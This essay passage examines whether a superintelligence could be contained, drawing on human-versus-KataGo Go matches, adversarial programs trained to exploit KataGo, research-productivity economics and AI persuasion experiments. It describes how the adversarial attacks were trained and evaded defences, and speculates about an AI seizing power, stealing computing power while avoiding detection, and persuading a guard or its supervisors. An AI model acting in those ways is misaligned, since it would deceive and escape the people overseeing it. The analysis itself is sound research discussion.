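In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, as AlphaGo Zero had. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

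Shin lost the first game badly and then won two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* puts his chance of winning the deciding game at 99% when it began. Such a figure estimates the result between players of equal strength. Shin's loss in the first game, with the same two-stone handicap, shows that it can greatly overstate a weaker player's chances.

For the second game, Shin chose a long opening sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less space to catch up. According to 羊城晚报, top players avoid fights with an AI because when it starts one, or leaves a threatened group of stones undefended, they can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. Like Deep Blue's opponent, Shin could infer that a surprising move was probably good without knowing why, and he planned his game so that he would seldom need to understand such moves.

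The match was close enough to be a useful measurement. Professionals used to guess that a top player would need three or four handicap stones against a perfect opponent, but Shin needed only two against KataGo, under generous time limits. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and KataGo might have done better with more time or with training against human-like opponents, as Leela had.

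### The weak program that beat KataGo

KataGo has also lost to a far worse player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat it. The attacker could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but could not see the network's internals. The attacker started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. KataGo stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its defeats. The attacker planned ahead by using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

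The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then quietly surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched enough to play well above human level. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

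A 97% score against KataGo would place the attacker about 600 Elo points above it. But the attacker loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. No single rating scale can fit all three results, so ratings predict outcomes well only among opponents who win in roughly the usual ways.

People could also learn the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

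These games come closer to strong uncontainability than anything in handicap chess. Here the observer is the machine, KataGo. It could see every stone of the attacker's plan, yet for most of the game it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. This is the result one would look for in a test of the strong claim. The attacker, whose plan KataGo failed to recognise, was by any ordinary standard the less intelligent of the two, which fits Yudkowsky's remark that such an agent need only search where the observer is weak.

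This gives critics some support, since it shows that a program can be far better on average and still be vulnerable to weaker opponents. But Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training a program to play a frozen copy of KataGo over and over, not by reasoning about it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as they know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. The owners of a dangerous AI could also train attacks against a frozen copy of it before release. They would need a way to score the attacks, which is easy in Go and hard for something like deceiving an auditor.

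Repairs proved difficult. In December 2022 KataGo's developer began to include ring positions in its training, and the original attacker all but stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against a version with the new training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences:

- **More training on prepared positions.** A later KataGo lost 91% of its games, at a moderate level of search, to an attacker with a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. A retrained ring attacker won 56% against a still newer version that searched much harder.
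- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The defender learned to beat every earlier attacker, but a fresh one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at moderate search. It won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. The last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% against very heavy search.
- **A different kind of network.** The team built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's network design. It lost 78% of its games to a ring attacker adapted to it.

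These results concern older versions of KataGo, which has continued to train. Shin won his games in 2026 on territory, without a trick of this sort. The attackers of 2024 may no longer beat the current version, because Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack is easy. But none of their defences withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program, and any claimed fix would have to pass that test.

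### Is the world like a board?

Critics of the analogy point out that a board game has fixed rules and no hidden information, and that players can practise it without risk. Leela learned to play without a rook from an enormous number of games, but an AI could not practise seizing power that way. People might notice its first serious attempt and switch the system off before it could try again.

Hidden information is the weakest of these objections, because programs have beaten professionals at poker, where players cannot see each other's cards, although the deck and the rules are known. Lack of practice is a more serious difficulty. An AI could rehearse parts of a plan, such as breaking into computers, on its own machines, but it could not rehearse a government's response. People would lack practice too. Xiong credited his win partly to many earlier games against the bot that starts without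 its queen, and nobody would have similar experience with a new superintelligence.

Defenders of uncontainability reply that the world offers far more options than a chessboard, so a smarter player has more ways to overcome a handicap. When Leela plays without a rook, it has to win with its remaining pieces. It cannot get outside help, buy another rook or persuade its opponent to resign. The games lend this argument some support, because complexity favours the better player, at least in chess. Leela does best in crowded, complicated positions and worst when its opponents exchange most of the pieces.

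That may not carry over completely. Leela can calculate the complications on a chessboard better than its opponent can, but much of the world's complexity is noise that neither side can foresee. People can use the additional options too, for example by cutting the power, changing the rules or consulting another AI, which would count as cheating in a chess tournament. Tseng and colleagues expect that making AI systems robust will be even harder in open-ended settings than in Go, so a richer world might also give an AI more blind spots for people to find.

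The size of the handicap matters as much as the number of options. A player with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, so skill can't make up for some shortages. An AI that began with a few stolen servers and no allies might be in that position. One that already ran a company's computers and wrote most of its software would have a much smaller handicap, or perhaps none. We can't use chess to decide which of these is the better comparison, because players agree on the handicap before they start.

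They also agree that time matters. In the odds games, the clock explained why grandmasters with an extra rook lost at blitz while international masters with one held their own in slow games. People who could make an AI wait for approval before each important step would be playing something like the slow game. An attack on computer networks could be over in minutes, which would be closer to blitz.

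## Whether greater intelligence brings diminishing returns

A chess player who finds the winning move can simply play it, but most other projects also need materials, experiments, time and other people's cooperation, which a cleverer plan doesn't supply. Some critics therefore think intelligence has diminishing returns, with each further unit adding less than the one before. They accept that a superintelligence would find options we had missed, but expect most of those options to be worth little.

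This objection is compatible with cognitive uncontainability. Its target is the further assumption that the unimagined options would make an AI much more powerful.

### How much faster thinking can help

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation has a limited effect on the whole. The same is true of projects. If thinking takes a fraction f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

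1 / ((1 - f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose thinking takes half the time. Thinking ten times faster then makes the project about 1.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed, because the other half takes as long as before. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this arithmetic against the idea of an intelligence explosion. If an AI can speed up nine-tenths of the processes that make up an algorithm but not the rest, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster.

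The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate an activity's share of the time from the speedup it would produce. In his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster would make progress fifty times faster. That implies that thinking takes about 98% of the time in AI research. In the same passage, he guesses that computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress by at most five times. A full fivefold gain would imply that computing takes 80% of the time. The two shares add up to far more than 100%, so they can't both be fixed parts of one project. Yudkowsky would presumably say that they aren't fixed, since he expects faster thinkers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.

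Amdahl's law assumes that people carry out the same steps, only faster, whereas a better thinker may skip some. Suppose a team would need ten month-long experiments to find a suitable alloy, and a better chemist needs only two. The laboratory work shrinks to a fifth, although each experiment still takes a month. Uncontainability is about finding different plans, so the law limits an uncontainable agent only where every workable plan includes the slow steps.

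How much an agent gains from finding better plans depends on how the values of its options are distributed. Suppose it examines some options at random and takes the best. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of ten options is typically worth about 93 and the best of a thousand about 99.9, so searching a hundred times harder gains very little. If instead one option in ten is worth more than 10, one in a hundred more than 100, and so on, the best of ten is typically worth about 15 and the best of a thousand about 1,440. Inventions and new businesses look more like the second case, because a few successes account for most of the value. Nobody knows which case better describes the options open to a superintelligence.

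### Does science advance in a straight line?

Chollet thinks the history of science already shows the limit. In his 2017 essay he called scientific progress "measurably linear", even though ever more people work on it with ever better tools. He argued that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, that mathematics was not moving much faster than in 1920, and that medicine had improved at a steady rate for decades. His 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming* had made the same claim about his own field and others he knew.

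Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so this is largely a matter of judgement. Economists have better data on technologies whose output they can count. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the study estimated that research effort must generally double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

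Thorstad cites a similar decline in medicine. Each billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending led to more than forty drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and argues that clever fishermen don't change what is left in the pond.

These figures support Chollet's claim that effort is growing, but not his claim that output grows in a straight line. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Output per researcher fell by a factor of 18 if measured as percentage improvement in the chip, but rose enormously if measured as transistors added. The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that growth can continue even as ideas become harder to find.

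The choice of scale also weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and in tasks such as weather prediction. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so linear gains in Elo mean exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are one. He could reply that a program that already wins 99 games in 100 gains little from better odds, which is true of chess, where a win is worth the same however lopsided the game.

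### Growth, bureaucracy and bigger brains

Yudkowsky's quickest answer to Chollet is a graph of the world economy, which has grown exponentially. Every input the economy needs must have kept up, or else people found a way to do without it. This is a good answer to Chollet's general claim that self-reinforcing systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice, but a poor one to the argument about returns to intelligence, because the economy grew while human brains stayed nearly the same. There were more people, more machines and many more scientists. Bloom and colleagues describe this same pattern, in which steady growth requires rapidly increasing research effort.

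Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about the recent history of science, but he blames human institutions. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) estimates that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite the vast increase in the number of scientists. He suspects that old scientists hold up new ideas until they retire, that funding agencies choose badly, and that each field has room for only a few leaders. He also points out that society must spend many years educating each new researcher, whereas an AI could copy itself.

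The point about copying is strong. The rest is guesswork, as he more or less admits when he writes that the sociology of science is not really his field. Moore's law is also hard to explain this way. He describes Intel, unlike an academic field, as a "centrally coordinated semirational agency", and chip companies had a strong incentive to spend their research money well. They still needed 18 times as many researchers to keep the same pace, which suggests that the problems did get harder.

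Yudkowsky infers from the fossil record that improvements in our ancestors' mental "software" made extra brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscle or fighting disease. Over time, natural selection should distribute energy so that an extra unit would help reproduction about equally wherever it went. If a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy, and more thinking would be of little use, the brain should shrink, just as a household with enough light spends less on electricity after buying efficient bulbs. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's as their software improved. Economists call a similar pattern the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource after learning to use it more efficiently.

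This is good evidence against sharply diminishing returns during that period. It is also evidence against the view that every modest gain in intelligence requires a huge increase in hardware, since a fourfold increase was enough. But Yudkowsky concedes that it provides very little information about the size of the returns. He adds that Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than ours and that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in recent evolutionary history. The returns may therefore have flattened out near the human level, and the argument about superintelligence concerns returns above that level.

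Natural selection also favours surviving offspring, not control over the world. If big brains were useful mainly for outwitting others of the same species, each generation could gain from being cleverer than its neighbours without the species becoming any more powerful. Trees in a forest similarly grow tall to compete for sunlight, though they would get the same amount if they all stayed short. Brains may also have grown because more energy became available. The primatologist Richard Wrangham has argued that cooking let our ancestors extract more energy from their food, which would have made a large brain easier to sustain even if it was no more useful.

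### Gains that pay for further gains

Diminishing returns can still add up to a large total if an AI uses each improvement to make the next. Suppose every improvement allows another that is k times as large. If k is 0.5, all the improvements together are twice as large as the first. If k is 0.9, they are ten times as large, even though each is smaller than the last. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit unless something outside the model stops it.

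Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the first reactor, built under Enrico Fermi in Chicago in 1942, k reached only 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. A small difference in k can therefore determine whether growth dies out or accelerates, and nobody has measured k for an AI that improves itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from data on past progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI does the research.

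If research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant, as the economists estimate, then progress ten times as fast would require ten times the effort at the start, and that effort would then have to double every 1.3 years. No human workforce can grow that quickly. The number of copies of a program might, as long as their owners could find enough computers, but ten times as many researchers rarely get ten times as much done.

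Like Caplan, Thorstad doubts that such growth would last. His example is the human population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population on that date was a little over eight billion.

### What else a clever mind needs

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter would help with each task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence. Similarly, an air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

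He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system. Cells, animals and machinery work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few results to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and unwilling people get in the way. The fifth is the laws of physics, the only limit he considers absolute.

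Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, perhaps by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on live animals. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing method based on part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that part since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

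CRISPR is a fair example of an idea that arrived later than it could have. The delay looks more avoidable in hindsight than it was, though, because bacteria have many other peculiarities that never led to anything, and biologists in the 1980s had no easy way to tell which were worth pursuing. By contrast, a reader in the online discussion of Amodei's essay doubted the limits he described, asking how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck couldn't be sped up or avoided when an AI could put more thought into it than our whole civilisation has put into any subject.

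At least one of the limits would hardly restrain the kind of AI that worries Yudkowsky. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would obey the law and respect people's wishes. An AI that did neither could steal computing power or data instead of waiting for permission, though it would have to avoid getting caught.

Yudkowsky suggests finding out what limits a field by checking whether its laboratories close at night. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so thinking twice as fast would help them little. Most other laboratories stand empty while the researchers sleep, which suggests that people are the scarce input. But researchers do manual work as well as thinking, and a cell culture doesn't grow faster when they think faster. Yudkowsky named pure mathematics as the field limited only by thinking, and AI's most impressive advances in 2026 were in mathematics.

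### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI advice helps people who lack practical skill. The study randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. About 5% of those with AI help completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

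So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The results for single tasks were slightly more favourable to the AI. For instance, 69% of the assisted group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference could have been due to chance.

The trial supports the view that practical skill is a bottleneck. A beginner can read a correct instruction to keep a sample sterile and still contaminate it, or fail to notice that the cells look unhealthy. Better ideas from an AI would not remove that difficulty if the beginner still had to carry them out. But the models were more than a year old by December 2026, and later ones may be much better at spotting what a beginner is doing wrong. The trial also can't show what an AI could achieve by advising trained biologists, controlling laboratory robots or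 ordering the work from a company.

### A sceptical forecast about forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) turn their scepticism into testable predictions. They accept that people are slow, but think speed does not matter for most tasks outside games. They argue that in many areas people already perform close to the best possible level, and that the remaining errors come from chance. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

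The mathematics of forecasting shows what they mean by unavoidable error. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 - p) + (q - p)^2.

The first term is the unavoidable error. For an event with an 80% chance, the best possible average score is 0.16, even for a superintelligence. A forecaster who says 70% averages 0.17, only slightly worse.

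But the chance of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has noticed a revealing detail in the polling data may correctly put the chance of a victory at 95% when everyone else says 80%. To be near the limit of forecasting accuracy, people would have to find nearly all the useful evidence and weigh it correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor give little reason to think that people do this.

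ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025 the institute reported that the superforecasters were ahead, with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 to the best model's 0.101 (lower is better). If the models kept improving at the same rate, they would catch up in about November 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028.

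*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false. On forecasting, the 2025 results showed the models closing the gap with the best humans but not overtaking them. Those figures are now too old to settle who is ahead. Even if the models had caught up, that would not refute the prediction, which concerns a clear lead over trained teams. The contest also includes questions on topics such as share prices as well as geopolitics.

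### Winning arguments by volume

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that come close to testing it. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text message with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

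| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13.9 |

The changes are relative to a chat unrelated to politics, and the figure for unlimited AI combines the first two experiments. No individual human in those experiments did reliably better than the AI.

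The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. It answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while a debater took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Making more claims was associated with greater persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. So speed made the difference in one of the two areas that Narayanan and Kapoor had picked to illustrate their view.

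In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7. These results refute the broader idea that trained humans are close to the limit of persuasion. They do not refute the prediction as worded, because people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test, with a £20 bonus, for that reason.

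The wording also leaves out much of what people fear. A guard might open a door for an AI without thinking he is acting against his own interests, because he believes he is following orders or preventing an accident.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading would matter a great deal to a political party seeking lasting support, but hardly at all to an AI that only needed to persuade someone once, for example to open a door.

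Getting people to have the conversation may be a greater obstacle. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

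The comparison shows that an AI can be very persuasive when people agree to listen and still have little influence through everyday use. This is less reassuring about an AI's supervisors, whose job is to read what it writes. The comparison doesn't show that hidden arguments are weaker than open ones, because a subject that comes up now and then gets far less attention than a conversation devoted to it.

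Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to superhuman persuasion, we should see it working outside experiments, and finds no evidence that it is. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who expects laboratory effects to appear at full size in elections. The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence that no one has used AI persuasion successfully, because a shift of a point or two is hard to trace and a covert campaign would try to stay hidden. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, more cautiously says only that turning this ability into real influence may be harder.

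### Better than people, or beyond them?

An AI can outperform people without doing anything they couldn't have thought of. The persuasion experiments are an unusually clear example because the researchers let 43 of the debaters study the AI. Over two four-hour sessions, these debaters practised against it, read its instructions, and looked up what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

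The debaters could see what the AI was doing but couldn't type fast enough to do it themselves, so their difficulty differed from that of the tenth-century observer of the air conditioner.

The experiments measured how much opinions and donations changed, not whether debaters could have recognised the AI's best messages in advance, so they did not test strong uncontainability. A Brier score does not test it either, because a model gets the same score whether it uses familiar reasoning or a pattern in the data that no human could recognise.

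People can also lose to methods they understand. Many contests reward whoever is slightly ahead, so even a small advantage from greater intelligence can decide an election or a race to break into a network. An AI that wrote five times as much as its opponents and never got tired might win many such contests without surprising them.
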